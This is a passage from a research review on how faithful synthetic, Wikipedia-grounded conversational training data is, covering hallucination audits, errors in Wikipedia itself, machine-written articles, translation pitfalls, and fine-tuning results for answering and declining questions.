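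Genie's unfiltered 53% is far below RefGPT's pass rate, although Genie's generator also had the passage. The difference in generators probably explains much of the gap. Yehudai and colleagues mainly used Falcon-40B, an open model that had only been pretrained, to show that their method doesn't need a model trained to follow instructions. Their annotators may also have been stricter than GPT-4.

### Preventing errors instead of discarding them

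Another group at IBM, working with the same generator, tried to stop unfaithful answers before the model wrote them. Sultan, Ganhotra and Fernandez Astudillo (2024), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Few-Shot Generation of Content-Grounded QA Conversations*, split each turn into as many as four steps, with a separate prompt for each:

1. Write the user's question.
2. Decide whether the passage answers it. If it doesn't, the assistant's reply is a fixed sentence that says so.
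3. Pick out the sentences of the passage that contain the answer.
4. Write the answer, with those sentences as the source or marked within it.

The second and third steps are meant to reduce hallucination. Sultan and colleagues generated five-turn conversations from 1,000 Wikipedia passages with and without these steps. They also tried using a second model, the instruction-tuned FLAN-UL2-20B, for the steps. The last column shows WeCheck, an automatic score for how well an answer agrees with its source.

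| Extra steps | Model for the extra steps | Questions answered | Answers copied word for word | WeCheck score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9% | 19.0% | 71.8 |
| Step 2 | Falcon-40B | 69.6% | 17.3% | 72.8 |
| Step 2 | FLAN-UL2-20B | 47.6% | 20.9% | 86.5 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | Falcon-40B | 58.4% | 58.5% | 80.6 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | FLAN-UL2-20B | 51.9% | 50.8% | 88.6 |

Sultan and colleagues report that faithfulness improved by up to 16.8%, which is the difference in points between the first row and the last. Using FLAN-UL2 to identify which questions the passage could answer accounted for 14.7 of those points. Falcon gained almost nothing when it did this itself. Its main weakness was evidently failing to detect when the passage lacked an answer, and therefore generating one anyway.

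The assistant answered fewer questions with both extra steps, 51.9% compared with 74.9% without them. The score leaves out the questions it declined, so part of the gain comes from removing hard cases from the average, as can happen with FActScore. Some of those refusals were mistakes. Measured against the verdicts of Mixtral, a stronger model, the full procedure recognised unanswerable questions more often (85.6%, up from 44.0%) but answerable ones less often (74.2%, down from 87.8%).

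Picking out sentences added only 2.1 points once FLAN-UL2 was checking answerability, but it raised the share of answers copied word for word from 20.9% to 50.8%. That is closer to dialog inpainting, where every answer is a copy. A developer who wants a student model to learn natural phrasing might reasonably stop after step 2.

### Human writers stray further

People asked to converse about a Wikipedia text also go beyond it, and more often than the models do. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists compare 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia with the snippets the writers had in front of them. The linguists found 19.7% of the replies wholly unsupported and another 42.3% partly unsupported, or 62% in all. Crowdworkers who labelled 4,000 replies put the total at 74.4%. In two similar collections, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat,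 the linguists' totals were 66.5% and 63.9%.

Dziri and colleagues count as hallucination anything that the snippet can't verify, including opinions, feelings and true facts from elsewhere, so these figures don't mean that people lied in most of their replies. About half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia are personal disclosures, which are normal in conversation. Without them, the rate would drop to around 30%. The snippets average 27 words, so a chatty writer runs out of material quickly, and the crowdworkers had little incentive to stick to the snippet.

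In one exchange, a person who is afraid of sharks asks whether the Wizard surfs. The snippet defines surfing, but the Wizard replies that they absolutely love it, and later mentions a hidden cove nearby with great waves. A student model that imitates this will claim hobbies it cannot have. The same reply is also unfaithful to the snippet's statement that suitable waves occur mainly in the ocean, because it adds the word "Pacific".

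Models trained on such replies can hallucinate more often than the people who wrote them. After Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia, with the snippet in its prompt, 81.2% of its replies contained hallucinations. CTRL, a version designed to keep to the snippet, brought this down to 36%. But 42% of CTRL's replies were faithful but unhelpful, mostly because it copied long stretches of the snippet without adapting them to the conversation.

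Many of the same researchers then hired crowdworkers, ten in the end, to edit about 5,600 of the conversations by hand for *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022). The workers replaced unsupported statements with supported ones, which they had to paraphrase from the snippet rather than copy. Where the snippet held no answer, the Wizard had to say so and offer something relevant from the snippet instead. In the edited surfing conversation, the Wizard says that it is a bot and can't surf, then describes what surfers do.

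The workers changed 84.7% of the Wizard's replies. They also changed 28.1% of the other speaker's lines, because many no longer made sense after the first edits. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset. A conversation has four or five Wizard replies, so if the remaining errors were independent, about 77% of conversations would be faithful throughout. That is well below RefGPT's pass rate, though the comparison is loose because the two audits used different standards.

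### A document in the prompt is not a restriction

Some methods give the generator a source text but don't require it to stay within that text, so they can easily be mistaken for grounded methods. In *synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, researchers find pairs of related documents in a large web collection and train a model to write the second document of a pair from the first. The model then reads other documents and writes a new companion to each. The source document only sets the subject. The model isn't trained to stay within it, so the facts in the companion can come from the model's memory.

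*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) reports how often the results contain factual errors. A language model sorted 10,000 documents from each source into three groups, including one for documents that couldn't be fact-checked, such as diaries and statements of opinion.

| | Not checkable | No factual error | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% |
| Synthetic, smaller run (10 billion tokens of source text) | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% |
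| Synthetic, larger run (50 billion tokens) | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% |

Among the checkable documents, the error rates are 2.6%, 23% and 13%. The errors include invented football transfers and wrong details about environmental certification. The judge had no source to consult and relied on its own knowledge, so it will have missed errors on obscure subjects, including in the real documents. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

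In *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), Zitong Yang, who is not part of the RefGPT team, covers this method alongside EntiGraph, which keeps much closer to its source. EntiGraph gives GPT-4 an article or story and asks it to discuss how the people, places and ideas in it relate to one another. Yang and his co-authors labelled 150 sentences of the output. About 53% were subjective, such as interpretations of a story. The source text supported 94.4% of the remaining 70 or so, with a margin of error from 88.9% to 98.6%.

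The contrast fits the view that telling a generator to stay within a document matters more than giving it one, but doesn't prove it. EntiGraph used GPT-4, while the bootstrapped documents came from a model with three billion parameters. The audits also differed, since one tested sentences for faithfulness and the other tested whole documents for truth. A clean experiment would give one generator the same passages with and without the instruction to stay within them, but none of these studies included one.

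Faithfulness scores here also depend on whether sentences or whole dialogues are scored. If 94.4% of factual sentences are supported and the failures are independent, a run of 20 such sentences will be fully supported only about a third of the time. On the dialogue-level scale that Yang and colleagues used for RefGPT, EntiGraph would score worse than Baize, even though most of its sentences are sound.

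### Newer models and longer documents

Most of the generators in these audits are old. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports results for 15 more recent models, including how well they keep to a document. People wrote the requests, which concern documents of up to 32,000 tokens in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Each prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague to meet the request.

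| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Newer models are not necessarily more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on questions answered from memory, but scored five points lower when given a document. GPT-5.1 did far worse than GPT-5. The leading models of late 2026 came out after these tests. Given these results, developers should measure those models' faithfulness rather than infer it from their general ability.

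The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard for summarising articles, a task closer to writing grounded conversations. A summariser can choose what to include, much as a generator that writes both sides of a dialogue can choose questions that the passage answers. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from one version of the leaderboard, in which the judge model also reads human-annotated examples. The rates range from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.94%. Vectara has since introduced a harder benchmark, with articles that it keeps private.

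All these rates depend on model judges, and the judges are weak. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's work, concedes that both specialised detectors and general models still struggle to identify hallucinations. Cheng and colleagues give enough detail to show how much. They compared judges with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which people had found fully supported. The published precision and recall imply these counts for the two judges they chose:

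| Judge | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Supported responses wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

On average the two judges passed about 70% of these responses, nine points fewer than people did, so the leaderboard may make models look less faithful than they are. For a developer who wants a filter, the unsupported responses that the judges pass matter more. If GPT-5 had filtered this set, it would have kept 205 responses and raised the share with full support from 79% to 89%. It would have thrown out 115, including 69 that were fully supported. Yehudai and colleagues quote two to four cents per call for generation, so a developer can afford to lose that many. But about one in ten of the remaining responses would still have contained something the document doesn't support.

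## Errors and gaps in the encyclopedia itself

A faithful conversation inherits any errors in its passage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RefGPT's datasets may therefore contain factual errors, typos and biases from Wikipedia, but they don't estimate how many.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often one statement in English Wikipedia contradicts another. This is more tractable than measuring the error rate directly, which would require checking a large sample of statements against independent sources. The researchers drew 700 atomic facts at random from a copy dated 1 November 2024. For each fact, a language-model agent called CLAIRE searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting evidence. It flagged 44 facts, and people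 confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, or between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts across the whole edition. The researchers treat the estimate as a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

A contradicted fact isn't necessarily false, since one of two conflicting statements may well be right. If the sample was as likely to include the right one as the wrong one, only about 1.6% of facts would be both contradicted and false. But an error that appears in just one place isn't counted, because it contradicts nothing else, so the true error rate could be lower or higher than 3.3%.

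If 1.6% of facts are wrong and the errors are independent, about 28% of dialogues that repeat 20 facts would contain at least one false statement. By comparison, only 2.5% of RefGPT's dialogues failed their faithfulness audit. Errors probably cluster in weak articles, which would lower the 28%, but Wikipedia could still introduce more false statements into grounded conversations than the generator does.

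François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table of the dukes gives the date as 1492, the year he was born. A filter would accept the wrong date if it checked the table instead of the correct article. The example comes from FEVEROUS, a benchmark of claims that people checked against Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the benchmark's claims labelled as supported could have received the opposite label if the checker had read a different article. In AmbigQA, a set of questions that should each have a unique answer in Wikipedia, 4.0% of the examples conflict with other information in the encyclopedia.

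Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 contradictions from a volunteer-maintained list of important articles. Of these, 54.7% involve numbers, and 23.0% are off by exactly one, often in a year. Conversations built from infoboxes consist largely of such dates and quantities. History had the highest published rate of contradictions (17.7%), and mathematics had a much lower one (5.6%). These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%, so the order is safer to rely on than the figures.

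CLAIRE works better as an aid to human editors than as an automatic way to clean passages before generating conversations. On a test set in which people had found 41% of the facts contradicted, CLAIRE alone classified 69.3% correctly, compared with 59% for labeling every fact consistent. It wrongly flagged some rounded numbers and different people with the same name as contradictions. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools of their choice.

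### Infoboxes and the prose beside them

Few published error rates, if any, cover infoboxes alone. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) calls inconsistency between tables "heavily understudied". In its example, the Chinese, Italian and German editions list different death rates for the Seven Summits, the highest mountains of the continents. *InfoSync* (2023) compares infoboxes across languages and describes facts that editors updated in one language but not in another, and facts that are missing from some languages.

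An accurate infobox can also lack information that appears in the article's text. WikiBio, a 2016 dataset for training models to turn tables into prose, pairs the infoboxes of biographies with the articles' opening text. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each pair in a sample. By majority vote, 62% of the sampled biographies mentioned something that a reader couldn't infer from the infobox. The workers' agreement was only fair (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because they disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer.

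One of the biographies describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. His infobox wrongly lists his musical genre as "Male", which a faithful conversation would have to repeat. It also gives his dates, birthplace, occupation and instrument, but no band. Training gives the model this infobox as input and raises the probability it assigns to "Silkworm", a word that isn't in the infobox. Over many such pairs, the model can lower its loss by learning that drummers' biographies tend to name a band, and by naming a plausible one.

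Some automatic scores reward the same habit. Dhingra and colleagues used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, to compare two invented sentences about Dahlquist. One that wrongly placed him in the Grateful Dead scored 0.79, while a correct one that called him a drummer from Seattle scored 0.73 because the reference didn't give his home town in those words.

Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, tested how much this mismatch matters. Human raters judged a small model's output for 200 infoboxes, and when the model had trained on WikiBio as it stands, they found 51% of its sentences faithful. She then gave each training pair a score for unsupported content. The simpler version is

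score = 1 − (words in the biography that also appear in the infobox ÷ words in the biography)

She sorted the pairs into five equal groups by score and started each input with a tag for its group. At test time, she always gave the model the tag for the cleanest group. This raised the faithful share to 76%, while the number of infobox cells mentioned per sentence fell only from 4.5 to 4.3. A second scoring method, which also allowed for paraphrase, reached 66% without reducing the number of cells mentioned. Training on the cleanest fifth alone worked less well because the model left out more of the infobox.

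The percentages were measured on a small model without pretraining, but the mismatch is in the data. Wiki-Conv avoids it in principle, because the generator writes its answers from the infobox instead of taking them from the article. The mismatch would return if a developer generated conversations from whole articles but stored only the infoboxes with them.

### Passages that another model wrote

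Grounding doesn't avoid reliance on a model's memory if another model wrote the passage from memory. Several groups have estimated how common such text is, using different methods:

- Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set two detectors so that each flagged at most 1% of articles from before March 2022, then ran them on new articles.
- Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, tracked words that language models favour, such as "crucial" and "additionally", in yearly copies of the encyclopedia.
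- Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors, ran a detector on articles from its own programmes and published the results in January 2026 in Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.
- Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, didn't need a detector. They studied WikiVault, a tool that Korean editors use mainly to translate articles, and which tags every edit.

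| Source | Text examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 | At least 4.36% with substantial machine-written content |
| Huang and colleagues | English articles in eight subject areas, up to January 2025 | Influence of about 1% in some areas |
| Wiki Education | 3,078 new articles since 2022 | 178 flagged (5.8%) |
| Song and colleagues | Korean Wikipedia, WikiVault's first ten months | 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of added content |

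The low figure from Huang and colleagues covers old articles as well as new ones, so it doesn't conflict with the others. The Korean figures reflect the work of just 55 editors, most of them experienced, who could revise the output before publishing it. Even so, articles began to arrive faster than the community could review them, and the community eventually limited the tool's use.

Wiki Education's staff spent a month reading the 178 flagged articles. Only 7% had fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant source that didn't contain the information. A conversation could be faithful to such an article and still repeat claims that another model made up. The review didn't include unflagged articles, so it doesn't show how much worse the flagged ones were.

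English Wikipedia banned text from chatbots in March 2026 but still allows AI-assisted translation, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Among the organisation's students, the share of new text flagged as AI-generated has fallen since mid-2025 but is still just above 10%. Most of the flagged text is in drafts and exercises. A developer can avoid nearly all chatbot text by using a copy of Wikipedia from before late 2022, but its facts will be older.

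### Problems that a faithfulness check can't detect

A copy of Wikipedia preserves its articles as they were on one day. If a passage names a town's mayor, a conversation based on it becomes wrong when the mayor changes, though it still matches the passage. Old copies also keep errors that editors have since corrected, and a student trained on the old text would still learn them. Semnani and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of contradictions tagged by editors and found that many had since disappeared from Wikipedia.

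Some false articles exist only briefly. In August 2024, one user changed the listed result of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and less than an hour later created an article about the conflict whose infobox listed an Albanian victory. Brooks and colleagues found that both detectors flagged the user's articles as machine-written. Moderators later deleted the articles, but any copy of the encyclopedia made in the meantime would contain them. Stating the copy's date in the answer ("As of November 2024 …") would help with facts that change, but not with claims that were never true. RefGPT's prompt doesn't ask for a date.

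Where a developer cuts the passage can also change its meaning. If the passage about R. J. Hampton Jr. had ended before his decision to return to Little Elm, a generator could reasonably have written that he moved to Montverde Academy, and a filter using the same shortened passage would probably not have caught the error.

Semnani and colleagues ran into a related problem when GPT-4o split 10,000 blocks of text into 89,300 atomic facts. An automatic search found 1,880 that something else in Wikipedia appeared to contradict. Annotators had the full original paragraphs, so they could spot and remove 925 facts that didn't reflect them faithfully, which left 955. About half of the apparent contradictions therefore came from how the model had extracted the facts. But the search would have picked out distorted facts disproportionately, and the 925 are only about 1% of all the facts extracted.

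Thin coverage is even harder to notice, because a filter can examine only the conversations that exist. Subjects without an article produce none, and very short articles produce few. Counting articles doesn't reveal the problem either. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that software generated over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition.

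Translating articles from a larger edition fills gaps but also carries over its editors' priorities. Song and colleagues found that Korean articles made with WikiVault kept English editors' choices about what to include and how to present it, and that the tool could not readily produce knowledge distinctive to the Korean edition. Wiki-Chat likely has the same limits, since it starts from English articles about India. A student could learn to discuss Indian subjects in Tamil or Odia but know only what English Wikipedia's editors chose to write about them. Some developers instead generate data directly from native-language editions.

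### Errors added in translation

Wiki-Chat's conversations are machine-translated one sentence at a time after they are finished, which can introduce errors that no check on the English version would catch. Short texts are especially risky. *InfoSync* gives the example of the infobox label "Died", which can become "overleden" (passed away) or "overlijdensplaats" (place of death) in Dutch. The second would label a date as a place. Full sentences provide more context, but Wiki-Conv's answers average only eleven words.

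Checking the translated conversation against the English passage is harder than checking the original. CLAIRE wrongly flagged the Japanese album title "DoriMusu 1" and its English equivalent, "Dreams 1", as a contradiction. A filter with the same weakness would discard good translations and still miss some bad ones.

Benchmark scores don't reliably show which translation model to trust. Some benchmarks use sentences from Wikipedia with human translations. When Huang and colleagues replaced the human translations with GPT-4o-mini's, the scores mostly rose and the ranking sometimes changed. In French, Facebook's NLLB trailed a Helsinki-NLP model 87.04 to 88.39 with the human translations but led 96.75 to 89.40 with GPT-4o-mini's. If machine translations enter Wikipedia and then the benchmarks, a model may score high partly because its style resembles another model's.

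Volunteers choosing websites for the *IndicLLMSuite* pretraining collection rejected any with clearly machine-translated content. But good text was scarce, so the collection also includes a large amount of material translated from English. This synthetic portion makes up 11.7 billion of the collection's 12.0 billion Assamese tokens. A student trained on both the collection and the conversations would have little natural Assamese from which to learn that a translated phrase was wrong.

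### Compared with the generator's memory

None of this means that a generator would do better without the passage. A fair test would use independent sources to check both statements from Wikipedia passages and statements that a generator made from memory about the same subjects. None of the studies above, including the audit of RefGPT, ran such a test.

Indirect evidence favours the passage over a model's memory for most subjects. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, real documents contained factual errors far less often than those the small model wrote, although the real documents came from the web at large. Passages are also easier to check, because Brooks and colleagues counted almost one footnote per sentence in new English articles, while a model's memory has no record of where a fact came from. *Ranking of Wikipedia articles in search engines revisited* (2011) describes a 2005 study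 of 42 science articles that found no serious difference in grave errors between Wikipedia and the professionally edited *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but more small errors in Wikipedia.

The passage should help most on obscure subjects, which the generator has learned little about. On famous subjects, a strong model may detect a wrong date in the passage, and a developer could prompt it to flag such conflicts for a person to check. If its flags were about as accurate as CLAIRE's, roughly half would be real contradictions.

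## Fine-tuning with the passage left in the training example

Open-book training lets the student find the answer in its prompt instead of recalling it. Suppose an example asks when the Howrah Bridge opened, and the prompt includes the infobox. The student can lower its loss by memorizing the date or by getting better at picking out the date that fits the question. Only the second helps with other examples too, so over thousands of examples, open-book training should mostly teach the student to find, restate and stay within the contents of a passage.

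If so, true but unfamiliar facts should do less harm here than in closed-book training, because the student never has to produce a date without a source. If the infobox had the wrong date and the conversation repeated it, the example would still train the student to read the passage accurately. A true sentence from outside the passage, such as the one about the bridge's missing opening ceremony, would do more harm because it would train the student to add things the passage doesn't contain.

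The argument only works if the passage contains the answer. In *ChatQA*, Liu, Ping and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA trained student models to read search results, and wanted some training examples to resemble those results. But the top five results for a question may not include the answer, and the researchers feared that training a model to answer anyway would encourage hallucination. They therefore combined four search results with a summary that contained the answer. This raised scores by 0.6 points on benchmarks that need a search and lowered them by 0.8 points on the others.

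### Synthetic conversations compared with human ones

Most experiments test whether synthetic conversations can replace human-written ones. The usual score is F1, which measures how many words a student's answer shares with a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1, their harmonic mean, is a poor measure of hallucination. If the reference is "3 February 1943", the correct answer "It opened on 3 February 1943" scores 67%, because half of its words are not in the reference. The wrong answer "3 February 1934" also scores 67%.

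ChatQA has one of the closest comparisons of human-written and synthetic conversations. Liu and colleagues first trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 128,000 general examples. In a second stage, they added questions and conversations about documents. They ran this stage once with 7,000 conversations written by annotators and once with 7,000 written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, all about documents from the web. Across ten benchmarks, the model averaged 54.14 with the human conversations, 54.08 with the synthetic ones, and 48.97 with neither. The conversations improved the average score, and it made almost no difference who wrote them.

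Lee and colleagues found an advantage for synthetic data. They generated dialogues from the same documents that people had used for four benchmarks. These are the F1 scores of Llama-2-13B-Chat on answerable questions, with the synthetic data filtered by a model judge:

| Benchmark | Trained on human data | Trained on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| OR-QuAC (answers from retrieved passages) | 14.5 | 22.5 |
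| MultiDoc2Dial | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| CoQA, longer reference answers | 37.8 | 44.1 |
| CoQA, short reference answers | 81.1 | 66.9 |

The last row shows how much F1 depends on length. CoQA's short reference answers average 2.5 tokens. The student trained on human data wrote answers of about the same length, while the one trained on synthetic data averaged 6.1 tokens, which lowered its precision. When three annotators compared answers to 100 CoQA questions, they preferred the synthetic-data student's answers 66% of the time and the human-data student's 7.4%.

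Some of the advantage may come from the amount of data. Lee and colleagues describe the datasets as comparable in size, but they generated almost 29,000 answerable dialogues for QuAC, while the human training set has 11,567. They also tested whether searching during generation helped. Llama's F1 on OR-QuAC was 28.3 after training on dialogues generated from single documents and 30.2 after training on dialogues generated with a search. For Merlinite-7B, their other student model, the scores were 27.2 and 28.2.

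Sultan and colleagues needed much less human writing. Their generator worked from six example conversations with 20 answerable and 12 unanswerable questions. They fine-tuned Falcon-7B on 10,000 generated conversations, half from their simplest procedure and half from the full four-step one. They tested it on QuAC, which is based on Wikipedia, and on DoQA, which is based on web forums about cooking, films and travel. Their score is the harmonic mean of the F1 on answerable questions and the percentage of unanswerable questions that the model recognised as unanswerable.

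| Training data | DoQA cooking | DoQA films | DoQA travel | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from the same benchmark | 36.6 | 32.2 | 35.9 | 49.7 |
| Human, from the other benchmark | 18.3 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 34.0 |
| Synthetic | 34.3 | 29.7 | 30.5 | 42.4 |
| Synthetic, then human from the same benchmark | 50.4 | 45.1 | 49.8 | 59.8 |

Synthetic data alone fell short of the benchmark's own training data on all four tests, but it was much better than human data from the other benchmark. The gains of 10.1 to 13.9 points came from using both synthetic and human data. The order mattered. On a separate set of cooking questions, a student trained on human data alone scored 35.7. Training on synthetic data first and human data second gave 48.1, while the reverse order gave 27.5. The last conversations a student trains on probably have the most influence on the form of its answers, and answers that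 look like the benchmark's score higher.

### Whether the answers stay within the passage

Yehudai and colleagues measured faithfulness directly. They fine-tuned Flan-xl, a Google model already trained on thousands of tasks, on question-answer pairs from Genie and from two human-written datasets, ASQA and ELI5. ASQA contains crowdworkers' long answers to ambiguous questions, and ELI5 contains answers from Reddit. The researchers aimed for 10,000 examples from each source, but ASQA has only about 6,300.

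The table shows results on ASQA's test questions. K-precision is roughly the share of an answer's words that appear in the passage. The entailment score estimates whether the answer follows from the passage, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference answer.

| Flan-xl's additional training | K-precision | Entailment | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 | 88.7 | 10.5 |
| ASQA (human) | 67.5 | 55.7 | 31.4 |
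| ELI5 (human) | 52.9 | 33.5 | 18.7 |
| Genie, from Wikipedia passages | 79.3 | 75.5 | 28.2 |
| *The human reference answers themselves* | 46.3 | 25.3 | – |

Training on synthetic data made the student more faithful than training on human data did. But researchers attached the passages to the human answers only after those answers were written, and in ELI5's case found the passages sufficient to answer only 65% of the questions. The experiment therefore compares grounded answers with ungrounded ones more than it compares models with people. On that reading, it supports the argument about what open-book training teaches, because students trained on answers the passage didn't support also gave unsupported answers to new questions.

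The most faithful student had no additional training. It gave short answers, often nearly copied from the passage, which scored badly against the long references. Fine-tuning made students less faithful, though the loss was smaller with synthetic data. The entailment scores need some caution because the same entailment model had filtered Genie's data, so a student could have learned kinds of error that this model misses. However, K-precision, which was not used in the filtering, ranks the students in the same order.

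The results were different on questions about medical research papers. Without additional training, Flan-xl had a k-precision of 60.6 and an entailment score of 38.2. Training on synthetic questions about medical papers raised these to 78.2 and 81.8, while training on synthetic questions about Wikipedia instead raised them to 84.2 and 73.1. Wikipedia articles would have taught the model little about the contents of the medical papers, yet it kept to those papers about as well as the model trained on medical questions. One would expect this if it had learned how to use a passage rather than the facts in it.

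FaithDial tests the replies themselves more closely, because its human editors corrected existing conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. Dziri and colleagues report that models trained on the edited conversations were significantly more faithful, and that the improvement carried over to CMU-DoG and TopicalChat without training on either. Human raters also found the models' replies more cooperative and engaging. However, people made the edits, so the result supports faithful training replies in general, not synthetic ones in particular.

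### The television manual

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, counted hallucinations in a small customer-service experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions and answers about the user manual for a Samsung television. One training set had 534 questions written by crowdworkers, with answers written by Llama and corrected by either a person or GPT-4o. Two synthetic sets each had 416 question-answer pairs, two for each of the 208 manual sections that the crowdworkers' questions had drawn on. Llama wrote one synthetic set and GPT-4o wrote the other, and GPT-4o corrected both.

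Three doctoral students in linguistics judged each model's answers to 100 questions. Half were ordinary questions about the manual, and half were from online forums and often couldn't be answered from the manual. The judges counted an appropriate "I don't know" as a good answer.

| Training data | Hallucinated answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 75 |
| Crowdworkers' questions, answers corrected by a person | 14 | 69 |
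| Crowdworkers' questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 13 | 70 |
| Synthetic, written by GPT-4o | 9 | 78 |
| Synthetic, written by Llama | 7 | 82 |
| Synthetic, written by Llama, with 100 added refusals | 6 | 91 |

GPT-4o itself, without fine-tuning, gave 88 good answers and hallucinated nine times. Models wrote the answers in every set, so the experiment compares the questions. The student did better with the synthetic questions, even though the crowdworkers' questions were shorter and more varied.

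The samples are small, and only the last student gave significantly more good answers than the untrained model. Its drop in hallucinations, from 13 to 6 in 100, could be due to chance.

A further test used all 534 of the crowdworkers' questions, which the students with synthetic training had not seen. Lewis and colleagues measured the perplexity of each synthetic question and answer, which is low when the student already gives the text a high probability. They then made two training sets, each half from Llama and half from GPT-4o, one favouring pairs with lower perplexity and the other favouring pairs with higher perplexity. The FActScore, measured against the manual, was 91.0% with the first set and 88.3% with the second, a statistically significant difference.

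Familiarity can therefore matter even with the passage in the prompt. But Lewis and colleagues calculated perplexity with the manual section in the context, so the score reflects the wording of the questions and answers at least as much as the facts. The result doesn't show that unfamiliar facts are harmful in open-book training.

### Learning to say that the passage has no answer

Simulated users mostly ask questions the passage can answer, so developers need to get refusals another way, such as by altering the passage. Lewis and colleagues replaced the correct manual section with a random one for 100 of their synthetic questions and had Llama write the replies. When asked how to select a picture mode, for example, Llama apologised and said the section didn't explain how. A user who gets such a reply at least knows that the assistant understood the question.

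Liu and colleagues deleted the answer from the document instead and used a fixed apology as the reply. For the human conversations, annotators had marked every part of the document that was relevant to a question. For the synthetic ones, software looked for chunks of text that shared many four-word sequences with the answer. Each version of the training data included 1,500 such examples. The two versions had almost the same average score on the ten benchmarks, but they produced very different behaviour:

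| Training conversations | Unanswerable questions declined (QuAC / DoQA) | Answerable questions attempted (QuAC / DoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 77.7% / 68.8% | 83.9% / 78.7% |
| Synthetic | 55.4% / 45.1% | 90.4% / 88.5% |

The student trained on synthetic data answered about half of the questions that it should have declined. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators' more accurate marking. That is plausible but puzzling, because if the software missed a paraphrase of the answer, the student would practise declining a question that the document did answer, which should make it decline too often. Perhaps the inconsistent examples made the pattern harder to learn.

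Adding more examples didn't solve the problem. Trained on human data, the student declined 75.1% of unanswerable QuAC questions with 1,000 unanswerable examples, 77.7% with 1,500, and 73.8% with 2,500.

More capable students can also be harder to keep within the passage. Liu and colleagues later applied a similar recipe to Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter model had their highest average score, 58.25, but declined only 48.3% of QuAC's unanswerable questions, compared with 63.4% for the 8-billion-parameter one. They found that these models tended to answer from their own knowledge when the document had no answer. Some of those answers may have been correct, but the training was not meant to produce them. The leading models of late 2026 know far more than Llama 3, so developers would need to test whether they share this tendency.

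Sultan and colleagues compared a student fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations from their simplest procedure, which had no checks for faithfulness, with one fine-tuned on 10,000 from the full procedure. The two students' overall scores were close, at 40.7 and 42.3 on QuAC, and the simplest procedure did slightly better on two of the three DoQA tests. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning can be fairly robust to noisy training data. But the student trained on the less faithful conversations tried to answer 57% of QuAC's unanswerable questions, while the other tried to answer 17%. This harm is hard to see in the overall scores because the student that guessed more also scored higher on answerable questions.

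Combining synthetic and human data had a similar drawback on QuAC. The overall score rose by 10.1 points, but the share of unanswerable questions that the student answered anyway rose from 14% to 25%. On the cooking and travel questions in DoQA, the student improved on both measures.

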